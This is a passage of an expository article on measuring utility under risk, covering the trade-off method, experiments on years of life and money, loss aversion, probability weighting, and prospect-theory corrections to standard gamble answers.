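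Prospect theory adds the condition that the sequence must not cross the reference point. The simplest safeguard is to ask questions in which every outcome is a gain, or every outcome is a loss. To see how much a crossing matters, suppose that the second person has the other 1992 parameters as well and comes to regard $144 as her reference point, while the gauge outcomes are again $36 and $64. Any step that lies wholly below $144 then adds 1.6 to her utility, and any step wholly above it adds 4.8. Above $144, loss aversion magnifies the difference between the two gauge outcomes but not the gain that has to offset it. (Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring loss aversion under ambiguity*, extended the method to sequences that do pass through the reference point.)

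Finally, the trade-off method needs an outcome that makes the two lotteries equally good. Köbberling and Wakker (2003), in *Preference Foundations for Nonexpected Utility*, call this requirement "solvability". If one outcome makes a lottery better than the alternative and another makes it worse, some outcome in between must make it exactly as good. Amounts of money satisfy this requirement, but a short list of health states usually does not, unless the states happen to be equally spaced in utility. Even years of life can fail, because a respondent who has already reached 70 further years may find no lifespan long enough for the next step. The standard gamble avoids the problem by adjusting a probability, which can take any value between 0 and 1.

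Abdellaoui (2002), in *A Genuine Rank-Dependent Generalization of the von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theorem*, uses that advantage but reverses the method. He keeps the outcomes fixed and varies the probabilities, so that the utilities cancel and the decision weights remain. For example, he can detect the certainty effect from the usual answers to a pair of choices devised by Allais, without knowing anyone's utility for the prizes. The reversed method works with any outcomes, including health states, but it measures the weighting function, so an analyst would still need a further step to find the utilities of health states.

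### Events with unknown probabilities

The derivation never uses the value of p, so an analyst can replace the coin with an event whose probability nobody knows, such as the success of an operation. The respondent's belief about the event affects which outcomes she names, but those outcomes are equally spaced in utility whatever she believes.

Wakker and Deneffe built their own questions this way. In one experiment, people imagined having one of two diseases with identical symptoms and had to choose immediately between two operations. For someone with disease 1, the common operation gave five years of life and the new one gave two. For someone with disease 2, the common operation gave six years in the first question, and respondents stated how many years the new one would have to give to make the two operations equally good. Their answer then replaced the six years in the next question. Most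 respondents asked how likely each disease was. The researchers told them that about 66% of older patients with these symptoms had disease 1 and that the figure was probably lower for young people like the respondents, but gave no further information. The exercises in Wakker's 2010 textbook, which Wakker (2013) reproduces in *Numbered Figures for Prospect Theory for Risk and Ambiguity*, use an election instead, with gauge outcomes of 1 and 8 and a starting outcome of 10.

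The analyst can also describe the probability in words, by saying that one outcome will "probably" result and the other will result otherwise. It doesn't matter if two people understand "probably" quite differently, as long as each gives it the same weight in every question. Wakker and Deneffe suggest telling respondents that the word always indicates the same likelihood.

Wakker and Deneffe do not recommend hiding probabilities that are available. They expected most people to answer better with stated probabilities, and left them out of their experiment to test the method under difficult conditions. But familiar events may suit some respondents better than artificial lotteries. They cite a 1972 experiment in which random devices, such as coloured chips in a box, usually produced more risk-averse utility curves than simulations of real decisions did.

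The event can also change what an outcome is worth to the respondent. Before a trip to Japan, for example, the value of a sum of money may depend on whether the exchange rate rises. The method still yields one standard sequence for money given that the rate rises and another given that it does not. If the two sequences differ, the analyst learns that the value of money depends on the event. But the two utility scales then have no common unit, so no one can work out the respondent's probabilities from her choices.

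### Measuring the same sequence twice

An analyst can test a standard sequence by repeating it with other gauge outcomes. The analyst picks a new lower gauge outcome g and asks the respondent for the G that makes (x1, p; g) as good as (x0, p; G). The new pair of gauge outcomes matches the step from x0 to x1 by construction. If the respondent is consistent, it will also match the later steps, and the new questions will lead to the same x2, x3 and x4. If they lead to different values, Wakker and Deneffe would have the analyst show the respondent the conflict and ask her to resolve it, since decision analysis aims for a utility function that she can endorse.

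Köbberling and Wakker (2004), in *A Simple Tool for Qualitatively Testing, Quantitatively Measuring, and Normatively Justifying Savage's Subjective Expected Utility*, report an informal experiment of this kind. It used even chances, a starting outcome of 10,000 and gauge outcomes of 1,000 and 8,000. The experimenter then asked some unrelated questions to make people forget their answers, and repeated the sequence with gauge outcomes above the highest value in the first sequence. The two sequences did not differ significantly, and the discrepancies were smaller than some effects of rewording the questions. Köbberling and Wakker suggest that, if careful experiments confirm this, people depart from expected utility mainly through basic inconsistencies, such as sensitivity to wording, and less through violations of its more sophisticated axioms.

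The test seems too weak to support that conclusion. The gauge outcomes were all below the first sequence and all above the second, so the ranking never changed within either sequence. A person with rank-dependent utility would therefore pass as easily as one who follows expected utility. The result is some evidence that the measured utilities are reliable, but it cannot show which of the two theories describes the respondents.

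An analyst can tell the theories apart only with a sequence in which the ranking changes. With gauge outcomes of $100 and $225, the person with a weight of 0.42 went from $144 to $315 and then to $608. If the analyst found two gauge outcomes below $144 that also took her from $144 to $315, her next answer would be $553. The step from $144 to $315 would then equal, in utility, both the step from $315 to $553 and the step from $315 to $608, which is impossible for any utility function that rises with money. Someone who follows expected utility would never give answers that contradict each other in this way.

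### The link to the axioms of expected utility

Köbberling and Wakker rule out such contradictions with an axiom they call trade-off consistency. Suppose a person's answers show that $310 instead of $200 is as good an improvement as $520 instead of $400. The axiom requires that no other pair of questions, with any other event or gauge outcomes, shows $315 instead of $200 to be as good an improvement as $520 instead of $400.

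They prove that a person satisfies this axiom if and only if she maximizes expected utility, provided that she can rank all lotteries consistently, prefers more money to less, and has preferences that never jump when outcomes change slightly. The theorem derives her probabilities from the consistency of her utilities, without assuming that she has any in mind. The probability of an event is the sure gain in utility that she finds as good as gaining one unit of utility if the event happens. The statistician Leonard Savage had derived both utilities and probabilities from preferences in 1954, but his proof requires infinitely many possible events, while this one works with a finite number.

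Köbberling and Wakker (2003) give corresponding results for the rival theories. Rank-dependent utility holds if contradictions never arise among lotteries that rank the events in the same order. Prospect theory also allows contradictions when an event brings a gain in one lottery and a loss in another, though its proof needs an extra condition that links gains to losses. The restrictions on the gauge outcomes and the reference point follow from these theories, because the restrictions identify the questions in which each theory rules out a contradiction.

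Both defenders and critics of expected utility as a rule for decisions can use the theorem. Given the background conditions, anyone who thinks the size of an improvement should not depend on the event or the gauge outcomes used to measure it has to accept expected utility. So a critic who accepts those conditions has to explain why the size should depend on the event or those outcomes.

### Forerunners

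In an essay published in 1931, the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring utility differences through pairs of gambles. He starts with a proposition that a person thinks is as likely to be true as false and whose truth does not matter to her in itself. Suppose she is indifferent between a gamble that gives her A if the proposition is true and D if it is false, and one that gives her B if it is true and C if it is false. The probabilities of one half then cancel, leaving u(A) − u(B) = u(C) − u(D), as MacBride and Marion (2019) show in *Notes to Frank Ramsey*.

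This cancellation depends on expected utility, because A and C are outcomes of different events. If a person ranks the outcomes from A down to D and gives the better outcome of each gamble a weight of 0.42, then 0.42·[u(A) − u(B)] = 0.58·[u(C) − u(D)]. Ramsey's method would treat these two utility differences as equal, although the first is 38% larger. In the trade-off method, both steps belong to the same event, so they have the same weight.

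In the 1950s the philosophers Donald Davidson and Patrick Suppes adapted Ramsey's strategy in *A Finitistic Axiomatization of Subjective Probability and Utility*. Their version uses a finite set of outcomes equally spaced in utility and involves no choices between a gamble and a sure outcome. They then tested the approach experimentally with the psychologist Sidney Siegel, as the three describe in *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility*. They still relied on an event with a probability of one half.

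The technique of repeating steps against a fixed gauge comes from conjoint measurement, a mathematical theory of measuring attributes by trading one off against another. A car buyer, for example, might say how much more she would pay for each of several improvements in fuel consumption. Decision analysts had long used a similar "saw-tooth" procedure for options with several attributes. Wakker and Deneffe applied the technique to uncertainty by treating the outcome on heads and the outcome on tails as two attributes of one option. The probabilities then correspond to the weights a buyer gives to price and fuel consumption.

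## What have experiments with the trade-off method found, and where does it fall short?

If people distort probabilities, the trade-off method and ordinary lottery questions should yield different utilities for the same person. Wakker and Deneffe tested this in two experiments, one about years of life and one about money. In both, they asked trade-off questions first, then certainty-equivalence questions, then probability-equivalence questions. They could not vary the order, because the last outcome of each person's standard sequence became the best outcome in the later lotteries. Practice or fatigue may therefore explain part of any difference between the formats.

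### Years of life

The first experiment used the choice between two operations, with gauge outcomes of two and five years and a sequence that began at six years. The 54 recruits were economics doctoral students in Copenhagen and psychology undergraduates and medical residents in Leiden. They answered on paper, in groups of about ten, and only imagined the outcomes. Wakker and Deneffe dropped 13 of them. One could not answer, five gave answers that implied a preference for fewer years, three left gaps, and four reached a point where no number of years was enough. Of the remaining 41, only 20 answered the probability-equivalence questions. The average answers were as follows:

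| Utility by the trade-off method | Trade-off outcome (years) | Certainty equivalent (years) | Chance judged as good as the trade-off outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | – | – |
| 0.25 | 11.3 | 10.1 | 0.535 |
| 0.50 | 17.0 | 15.2 | 0.698 |
| 0.75 | 23.1 | 21.4 | 0.875 |
| 1 | 31.5 | – | – |

If people followed expected utility, the two columns of years would match and the chances in the last column would equal the utilities in the first, but neither was the case. The certainty equivalents were significantly lower than the trade-off outcomes, so they made people look more averse to risk. The probability answers made people look much more risk averse still. Of the 20 people who gave them, 14 were above the predicted value on all three questions, and nobody was at or below it on all three.

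The certainty equivalents fit Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates of probability weighting well. The average answer for an even chance, 15.2 years, lies about two-thirds of the way from 11.3 to 17.0, which gives it a utility of about 0.42. Tversky and Kahneman estimated the same weight for a 50% chance of a gain.

Probability weighting alone cannot explain the probability answers. If people saw only gains, these answers would imply a weight of 0.25 for a 53.5% chance, which is less than the 0.42 for a 50% chance, even though weights should rise with probability. Wakker and Deneffe suggest that scale compatibility raised the answers, meaning that people who have to state a probability pay more attention to the risk. A reference point at the sure outcome would also raise them, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

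### Money

The second experiment recruited 14 finance researchers in Mannheim and 28 economics students in Maastricht, and Wakker and Deneffe analysed the answers of 36 of them. The subjects imagined choosing between two investments in a foreign country before an election. Payments were in units of 1,000 German marks or Dutch guilders, each unit then worth about $600. If candidate 1 won, the common investment paid 80 and the new one 10. If candidate 2 won, the common investment paid 100 at first, and subjects stated what the new one would have to pay.

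The students asked for much larger amounts than the researchers did. Wakker and Deneffe therefore expressed each outcome as a fraction of the distance from the start to the end of that person's own sequence. This also allowed them to compare money with years:

| Average answer | Years | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the outcome with a trade-off utility of 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Position of the sure outcome as good as an even chance | 0.39 | 0.46 |
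| Chance judged as good as the outcome with a trade-off utility of 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.56 |

Someone with linear utility who followed expected utility would score 0.5 everywhere. The trade-off results for years and money did not differ significantly, but answers in the other two formats were significantly more cautious for years than for money. Wakker and Deneffe conclude that utility is about equally curved for both, and that people are more cautious about years because they depart further from expected utility when their lives are at stake. An analyst who assumed expected utility would conclude that utility is more curved for years.

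The first half of that conclusion has limited support, because samples of 41 and 36 could easily miss a real difference, and Wakker and Deneffe describe the similarity as a coincidence of the ranges they chose. The second half raises a problem for prospect theory, in which the weight of a gain depends on its probability and rank, not on whether the gain is money or years. The calculation that gave an even chance a weight of 0.42 for years gives about 0.49 for money, and the certainty equivalents for money did not differ significantly from the trade-off outcomes.

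### Harder questions and an easy shortcut

Subjects found the trade-off questions harder at first because both options are risky and there are four outcomes to compare instead of three. Wakker and Deneffe expected the questions to become easier with practice, because the gauge outcomes never change. They also argued that people naturally decide by weighing a gain in one event against a loss in another, but they tested neither claim. The difficulty may not distort the results much. Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and Paraschiv (2007) report in *Loss Aversion Under Prospect Theory* that an earlier comparison for gains found no significant difference between trade-off utilities and certainty-equivalence utilities corrected for probability weighting.

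A subject can also avoid thinking by adding the same amount at every step, which makes utility look linear. In Wakker and Deneffe's experiments, 16 of 81 subjects did so (the total apparently includes the four who ran out of years). The seven of these who were in the money experiment all added exactly 70, the difference between the gauge outcomes. But 12 of the 16 answered every certainty-equivalence question with the lottery's average payoff. They may have been calculating both times, or their utility may have been linear. Certainty-equivalence questions have a similar shortcut, which 20 subjects seem to have used. Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2013), in *Source-Dependence of Utility and Loss Aversion*, looked for constant steps among 72 students and found little sign of them.

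### How errors travel along the sequence

Each answer in a standard sequence becomes part of the next question, so errors accumulate. If each answer adds an independent error with the same standard deviation, and earlier errors carry over unchanged, the variances add up. The standard deviation after n steps is then √n times that after one step. The error in the ninth outcome is therefore typically three times the error in the first, as Wakker and Deneffe point out.

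An early mistake changes every later amount in the sequence, but it distorts the utilities less than this suggests. For example, a person with square-root utility might have a correct sequence of $100, $144, $196 and $256. If she says $150 by mistake in the first question and then answers correctly, she will name about $203 and $264. On a scale from 0 at $100 to 1 at $264, the analyst assigns utilities of 0.33 to $150 and 0.67 to $203, while the correct values are 0.36 and 0.68. Her later steps are still equal to one another in utility.

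Two research teams simulated the effect of such errors, in 2000 and 2005, and found it negligible. Abdellaoui and colleagues repeated both simulations with their own data in 2013 and reached the same conclusion. They also asked subjects for the fourth outcome of the sequence twice, and the two sets of answers agreed almost perfectly. Kpegli, Corgnet and Zylbersztejn object in *All at Once!* (2020) that later stages of the analysis treat the elicited outcomes as exact. Simulations of random error also leave out systematic mistakes, such as the constant-step shortcut, which do not average out across people.

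### Real money gives a reason to exaggerate

Chaining also gives subjects a reason to overstate their answers when they receive real money. Kpegli and colleagues give an example with two chained questions, each comparing two 50-50 lotteries. The starting outcome is $10, the gauge outcomes are $1 and $5, and the experimenter pays out one of the four lotteries at random. The subject's first answer is a prize in two of the lotteries and the second is a prize in one. By adding $10 to both answers, the subject raises the average payment by $3.75 and can never end up with less. Even if subjects receive only the lotteries they choose, a high first answer improves the later lotteries.

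Many researchers avoid the problem by using imaginary outcomes, including Wakker and Deneffe, and Abdellaoui and his co-authors in 2007 and 2013. Abdellaoui and his co-authors point out that nobody would volunteer to risk large losses. They also cite reviews that found no systematic difference between real and imaginary payoffs in the general pattern of answers to such questions, although real money tends to make answers less variable and less risk seeking.

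Another option is to make the chain hard to notice. Van de Kuilen and Wakker (2009), in *The Midweight Method to Measure Attitudes towards Risk and Ambiguity*, paid one person in each session of about 11 according to a randomly selected choice, with prizes from €30 to about €250. Subjects only chose between pairs of lotteries. A computer used these choices to narrow down the point of indifference, then used the middle of the final interval in later questions, so subjects never saw that value before it reappeared. When a questionnaire asked about their reasons, nobody mentioned the chaining. This is reassuring, though someone who exploited it might not have admitted it.

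Kpegli and colleagues recommend a more direct solution, a payment scheme called Prince. The experimenter decides which choice will count before the subject answers any questions, so no answer can improve the options in that choice.

### Measuring the weighting function

In 2000 Mohammed Abdellaoui, and separately Han Bleichrodt and José Luis Pinto, used standard sequences to measure decision weights as well as utilities. *A tractable method to measure utility and loss aversion under prospect theory* (Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and L'Haridon, 2008) reports that Abdellaoui found weights of 0.39 for a 50% chance of a gain and 0.46 for a 50% chance of a loss. These are close to the 1992 estimates of 0.42 and 0.45, but Abdellaoui obtained his without assuming a formula for the weighting function, an approach researchers call "parameter-free".

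The midweight method of van de Kuilen and Wakker needs only three gains, x0, x1 and x2, that are equally spaced in utility. The analyst describes a lottery that gives x2 with probability a, x1 with probability d and x0 otherwise. The respondent then states what chance q of x2, with x0 otherwise, would be exactly as good. Moving from the first lottery to the second turns some of the chance of x1 into a chance of x2 and the rest into a chance of x0. The improvement is worth

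[w(q) − w(a)]·[u(x2) − u(x1)]

and the deterioration costs

[w(a + d) − w(q)]·[u(x1) − u(x0)].

The two utility differences are equal and cancel, which leaves

w(q) = [w(a) + w(a + d)] / 2.

With a = 0 and d = 1, the first lottery is a sure x1 and q is the probability whose weight is one half. The analyst can then replace d with that probability to find the probability whose weight is one quarter, and so on. Eleven answers yield nine weights this way, compared with five under the methods from 2000.

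Van de Kuilen and Wakker tried the method on 78 students in Amsterdam and dropped 14 who gave erratic answers or, for example, always chose the same side of the screen. Utility was close to linear for the rest, with median outcomes of €60, €92 and €123. The weights were more surprising:

| Weight | Median probability with this weight |
|---|---|
| 1/8 | 29% |
| 1/4 | 43% |
| 1/2 | 62% |
| 3/4 | 82% |
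| 7/8 | 91% |

The median respondent gave every one of these chances less weight than its probability, including the smallest. The 1992 formula instead overweights small chances, giving a chance of about 5% a weight of 1/8. Most studies agree with the 1992 pattern, including about 50 that van de Kuilen and Wakker count. They suggest that their own questions made people more sensitive to probability than usual because the outcomes stayed fixed and only the chances varied. When they asked other students to bet on the temperature in Eindhoven, without giving probabilities, the students overweighted unlikely events, as in most studies. They conclude that probability weighting is volatile and depends on how researchers measure it. This favours the trade-off method over correcting answers with a standard weighting function.

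### Connecting gains to losses

An analyst cannot estimate the loss-aversion coefficient λ from two separate standard sequences, one of gains and one of losses, because each sequence has its own unit of utility. To compare the units, the analyst needs a gain and a loss whose utilities are equally far from zero.

Abdellaoui and colleagues found such a pair in 2013 with three questions about even chances:

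1. What loss L makes an even chance of gaining €2,000 or losing L exactly as good as nothing?
2. What sure gain is as good as an even chance of €2,000, with nothing otherwise?
3. What sure loss is as bad as an even chance of losing L, with nothing otherwise?

The first answer means that the weighted values of €2,000 and L cancel out. The second and third answers replace them with a sure gain and a sure loss, so those must cancel out too. If utility is linear over this range, the sure gain divided by the sure loss is λ. For example, someone with linear utility and the 1992 parameters would set L at about €830, because 0.42 × 2,000 = 2.25 × 0.45 × 830. She would then name a sure gain of €840 and a sure loss of about €373, which gives a ratio of 2.25. Dividing €2,000 by €830 would give 2.4, because that ratio still contains the two decision weights.

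From there they extended the sequence in both directions, using losses as gauge outcomes for the gains and gains as gauge outcomes for the losses, so no outcome had to change sign. The median ratio among the 72 students was 1.86 when they knew the probabilities and 2.00 when they did not, and the difference was not significant. The researchers also repeated part of the sequence of gains with a different gauge outcome. Prospect theory predicts that this change does not affect the amounts, and the answers largely agreed, with one borderline difference when the students knew the probabilities.

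The 2007 method of Abdellaoui and colleagues was longer. They first used short trade-off sequences to find the probability to which each person gave a weight of one half. The medians were 60% for gains and 59% for losses. With that probability, a single certainty-equivalence question can correctly halve any interval of utility. They then measured the utility of losses of up to 100,000 French francs (over a year's income for their subjects), linked one of those losses to a gain through three questions like the ones above, and measured the utility of gains.

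The 48 students in this experiment mostly had concave utility for gains and convex utility for losses, so each further franc mattered less in both directions. Power curves fitted to each student's gains had a median exponent of 0.72. The same answers would have given 0.58 if analyzed under expected utility, so ignoring probability weights would have exaggerated the curvature.

Gains had to be almost twice as large as losses to have the same absolute value. But with curved utility, λ can mean several things, and the researchers calculated five versions from the same answers:

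| What the coefficient compares | Median | Loss-averse subjects, out of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| The value of a loss and of an equal gain | 1.69 | 39 |
| The slopes of the curve just below and just above zero | 2.54 | 35 |
| The slopes at a loss and at an equal gain | 1.48 | 30 |
| The lowest value per franc lost and the highest per franc gained | 0.74 | 15 |
| The lowest slope for losses and the highest for gains | 0.43 | 13 |

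Abdellaoui and colleagues consider the last two too strict for empirical work because they leave most people unclassified. Even under the first three, λ ranges from 1.48 to 2.54, so a figure for λ means little without its definition. One of the consistency checks also failed. For four pairs of gains and losses with equal absolute values, subjects stated the chance of the gain that would make them indifferent between the gamble and receiving nothing. The values cancel, so prospect theory predicts the same chance each time, but the medians ranged from 52% for the smallest pair to 64% for the largest.

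### A shorter method without chaining

The 2007 method takes 18 to 20 measurements, each made up of several choices. Abdellaoui and colleagues reduced this to 10 to 12 in 2008 by assuming that utility is a power function. They ask several certainty-equivalence questions with the same probability, so only one decision weight δ is involved. If G is the sure gain that a person finds as good as the lottery (x, p; y), then

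G = [δ·(x^α − y^α) + y^α]^(1/α),

and the analyst chooses the δ and the exponent α that best fit the answers. The same procedure for losses gives a second weight and exponent, and one mixed lottery then determines λ. No answer affects a later question within either set, so errors do not accumulate there.

They tested the method on 47 students. The median exponents were 0.86 for gains and 1.06 for losses, and the median λ was 2.61. A single model fitted to everyone's answers gave a λ of only 1.60. The experiment also clearly showed the bias from probability weighting. Under expected utility, the median exponent for gains was 0.80 when the lotteries offered even chances and 0.53 when they offered two-thirds chances, although the same people answered both sets of questions. When the researchers also estimated the decision weights, the difference was no longer significant.

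With this shortcut, λ can depend on the unit of currency. Kpegli and colleagues, following Wakker's 2010 textbook, show that if the exponents for gains and losses are α and β, multiplying every amount by μ multiplies λ by μ^(α − β). With the medians from 2008, switching from euros to cents multiplies λ by 100^(−0.20), or about 0.40. A coefficient of 2.61 becomes 1.04, so loss aversion almost disappears even though the participants' answers are the same. This happens because λ in this model compares a loss of one unit with a gain of one unit, while the experiment used amounts in the hundreds and thousands of euros. The problem does not arise if the analyst uses the same exponent for gains and losses, or for the 2013 ratio of a sure gain to a sure loss, where the unit cancels.

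## How do Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker correct ordinary lottery answers?

The trade-off method cannot correct answers to standard gambles that researchers have already collected, and it rarely works for health states, which do not come in fine steps. In 2001, Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker proposed keeping the ordinary questions but calculating utility from the answers with prospect theory instead of expected utility. Wakker and Anne Stiggelbout had shown in 1995 how to correct for probability weighting, and the 2001 formulas also correct for loss aversion.

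### Correcting a probability-equivalence answer

The best outcome has a utility of 1, the worst has a utility of 0, and the sure outcome has an unknown utility U. The respondent has said that the sure outcome is exactly as good as a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. Bleichrodt and colleagues again take the sure outcome as the respondent's reference point, and cite four studies in support, including their own from 2001.

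If she keeps the sure outcome, she stays where she is, at U. If she takes the lottery, she may gain 1 − U or lose U. Her answer therefore means that

U = U + w+(p)·(1 − U) − λ·w−(1 − p)·U.

The U on each side cancels, which leaves the weighted gain equal to the weighted loss:

w+(p)·(1 − U) = λ·w−(1 − p)·U.

Collecting the terms in U gives the correction:

U = w+(p) / [w+(p) + λ·w−(1 − p)].

Without loss aversion or probability weighting, the right-hand side is p/(p + 1 − p), which equals p. With the 1992 parameters, a stated chance of 75% has a weight of 0.57, and the remaining 25% chance of loss has a weight of 0.29. Multiplying 0.29 by 2.25 gives 0.66, so the corrected utility is 0.57/(0.57 + 0.66), or about 0.46.

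The formula is easier to understand in terms of odds:

U/(1 − U) = (1/λ) · w+(p)/w−(1 − p).

Loss aversion divides the odds by 2.25 whatever the answer is, while the effect of weighting depends on the probability. For a stated chance of 50%, weighting lowers the odds only from 1 to 0.93. For 90%, it cuts them from 9 to 4.2, and loss aversion cuts them again to 1.9, which corresponds to a utility of 0.65. At 10%, the two effects almost cancel because the respondent overweights the small chance of a gain, so the corrected utility is still about 0.10.

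Lipman and colleagues, who use the same formula, point out that it holds only if the sure outcome is the reference point. If a respondent instead sees every outcome as a gain, then with the 1992 weights she would state a probability of 65% for an outcome with a true utility of 0.5, and the formula would convert her answer to 0.38. The corrected utility would be 0.12 too low, an error almost as large as the 0.15 by which her original answer was too high.

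### Correcting a certainty-equivalence answer

Now the lottery is fixed and the respondent names a sure outcome c that is exactly as good. If she starts from the worst outcome, everything else is a gain. As in the earlier dollar example, the utility of c is then the weight of the stated chance:

u(c) = w+(p).

If she starts from the best outcome, everything else is a loss. The sure outcome falls short by 1 − u(c), and the lottery falls short by 1 with a weight of w−(1 − p). Loss aversion multiplies both shortfalls, so

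λ·[1 − u(c)] = λ·w−(1 − p),

and therefore

u(c) = 1 − w−(1 − p).

λ cancels in both cases, so the analyst needs only a weighting function. The following table gives the corrected utilities under the 1992 parameters. Under expected utility, every entry would equal the number in the first column.

| Chance of the best outcome | Probability equivalence, starting from the sure outcome | Certainty equivalence, outcomes seen as gains | Certainty equivalence, outcomes seen as losses |
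|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.83 |

For an even chance, whether the certainty-equivalence correction raises or lowers the utility depends on the reference point. Bleichrodt and colleagues favour the version for gains because the 2001 answers suggested that people took death, the worst outcome, as their reference point. If people use the sure outcome instead, as the think-aloud study by van Osch and her colleagues suggests, the probability-equivalence formula applies here too and lowers the utility to 0.29.

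### The experiment

To test the corrections, Bleichrodt and colleagues put all three kinds of question to the same people. The published data cover 48 participants. Each built a standard sequence of six steps, starting from zero years of life. They also named certainty equivalents for lotteries with chances of 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%, and stated the chances that made a lottery as good as each of the five intermediate outcomes in their own sequence. Half answered the certainty-equivalence questions before the probability-equivalence questions, and the rest did the reverse. The researchers excluded three other people, two who refused to make trade-offs and one whose sequence rose by exactly ten years at every step.

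The two ordinary formats gave systematically different utilities under expected utility. The corrections removed this systematic difference. Bleichrodt and colleagues later noted that the corrections used Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 values. Those values came from other people's choices between sums of money, so nobody had tuned them to make these answers agree.

The trade-off answers provide another check that does not depend on those values. The next table applies the formula to the median probability-equivalence answers in the published data and to the answers of participant 37, whose sequence was 0, 3, 5, 7, 10, 14 and 19 years.

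| Utility by the trade-off method | Median stated chance | Median, corrected | Participant 37, stated chance | Participant 37, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.76 |

Before correction, the utilities from participant 37's lottery answers are on average 0.21 higher than the trade-off utilities. After correction, the average gap is 0.07, and the last three utilities are slightly too low instead of too high. One person's results only illustrate the correction, and it would be easy to pick someone for whom the formula does badly. The medians are more informative. They show a similar overstatement, and the correction reduces the average gap from 0.21 to 0.04.

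The medians also show that the corrections bring the two ordinary formats closer to agreement. The median participant found 8 years as good as a 25% chance of the best outcome, and 20 years as good as a 75% chance. Under expected utility, 20 years must then have three times the utility of 8 years. But the probability-equivalence answers, also under expected utility, imply a ratio of only 1.4. (This uses linear interpolation between the points of the median standard sequence, which are 0, 2, 5, 8, 12, 16.5 and 23 years.) The corrections change the ratios to 2.0 and 2.2, and the trade-off utilities give 1.8.

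These figures are only a rough check, since the median answers to different questions can come from different people. They also can't establish the reference point in certainty-equivalence questions, because the version of the correction for losses gives a ratio of 1.9. The weighting parameters and λ came from elsewhere, but the evidence that people take death as their reference point came partly from the same answers that the formulas were supposed to reconcile. This made the test of the corrections less independent than the borrowed parameters suggest.

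### Average parameters for individual people

The formulas need values for λ and the two weighting functions, and an analyst who asks only the ordinary questions cannot learn the client's own values. Bleichrodt and colleagues use averages instead, and describe their estimates of the biases as speculation. The averages may fit a particular client poorly, since they report that every study has found wide variation between individuals. In their own later experiment, the middle half of the estimates of λ typically spanned about 1.5.

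Such a range makes a large difference to the result. With a stated chance of 75% and the 1992 weighting functions, the corrected utility is 0.61 for someone with a λ of 1.25 and 0.41 for someone with a λ of 2.75. Using the average λ gives both of them 0.46.

But an analyst who leaves the answer alone is also guessing at the parameters, by assuming that λ is 1 and that weights equal probabilities for every client. That assumption is wrong for the typical person, and the direction of the error is known. In the same example, a person with no loss aversion would still have a utility of 0.66, not 0.75, because of probability weighting. The corrected figure of 0.46 is closer to the truth than 0.75 for anyone whose λ is above about 1.26. The average correction can therefore be far off for a particular client and still be the better choice.

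The published data allow a rough estimate of how often the correction helps. The 48 participants gave 240 probability-equivalence answers. The correction moves 169 of them (70%) closer to the person's own trade-off utility and the other 71 further away. It does harm for participant 41, whose stated chances of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.70 were already below the trade-off utilities. The formula lowers the last of these to 0.42, while the trade-off method gives 0.83. For participant 17, the correction is much too small. It lowers the first answer from 0.90 to 0.65, but the trade-off utility is 0.17. Some of these failures may be due to mistakes in the trade-off answers.

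How much these individual errors matter depends on who will use the utilities. A health agency that wants one value for asthma averages over many people, so some of the errors offset one another. When a single patient is deciding about surgery, no averaging offsets the error from a λ that describes the average person well but is far too high for her.

Lipman and colleagues therefore argue for measuring each person's utility curvature, loss aversion and probability weighting separately. They also avoid assuming a formula for these functions, since the wrong one can leave a bias after the correction. Their procedure uses the trade-off method to measure the utility of years of life, then applies the results to the person's standard gambles about health states. This avoids the difficulty of placing health states in a standard sequence, but loses much of the original proposal's convenience. The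 experiment took each of their 99 students about 55 minutes, including the ordinary questions.

A statistical compromise is available when each person can answer only a few questions. *Flexible estimation of parametric prospect models using hierarchical Bayesian methods* (2025) describes a method for estimating prospect theory that combines prior knowledge with differences between individuals. In models of this kind, a person's estimates usually stay near the group average when her answers provide little information, and move away from it as evidence accumulates. An analyst could then use personal parameters in the 2001 formulas without trusting every noisy answer.

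### Talking to the client first

Bleichrodt and colleagues recommend the formulas as a fallback for when the analyst cannot hold an interactive session to deal with the biases directly. In such a session, the client resolves conflicts between her own answers, as Wakker and Deneffe suggested for standard sequences. For example, a client may have said that 15 years was equivalent to an even chance of 40 years or immediate death, but later demanded a 70% chance of the 40 years before she would give up the 15. When the analyst points this out, she may decide that she overlooked something in one of the questions or settle on a value between the two. Either way, the revised answer reflects her own judgement rather than other people's average behaviour.

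Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, turned this idea into a survey procedure. They first collect people's "untutored" choices between risky options. They then show each person the choices that conflict with the axioms of a version of expected utility that covers decisions over time, and let the person reconsider. Their reason is much the same as the one behind the corrections, but the respondent decides what to revise, whereas the corrections use a formula.

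A session like this takes time and requires a client who is available and well enough to take part. It is impossible for an old survey whose respondents can no longer be reached. Even when a session is possible, final answers that agree may still be biased, because the client may have given way to the analyst or repeated her first number. In these situations, the formulas at least have explicit assumptions, and another analyst can redo the calculation with different parameters.

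A corrected utility can also lead to advice that contradicts the patient's own answer. Suppose a patient says she would need a 90% chance of full health before risking an operation that would otherwise kill her. She would presumably refuse an operation with a 75% chance of success. But the corrected utility of her illness is 0.65, and the expected-utility calculation uses 75% rather than its decision weight, so the operation has the higher expected utility. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker can defend recommending it because they regard probability weighting and loss aversion as biases in her answer. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object to such reconstructions in general because, they argue, these assume a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell.

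## Have the corrections held up in later tests?

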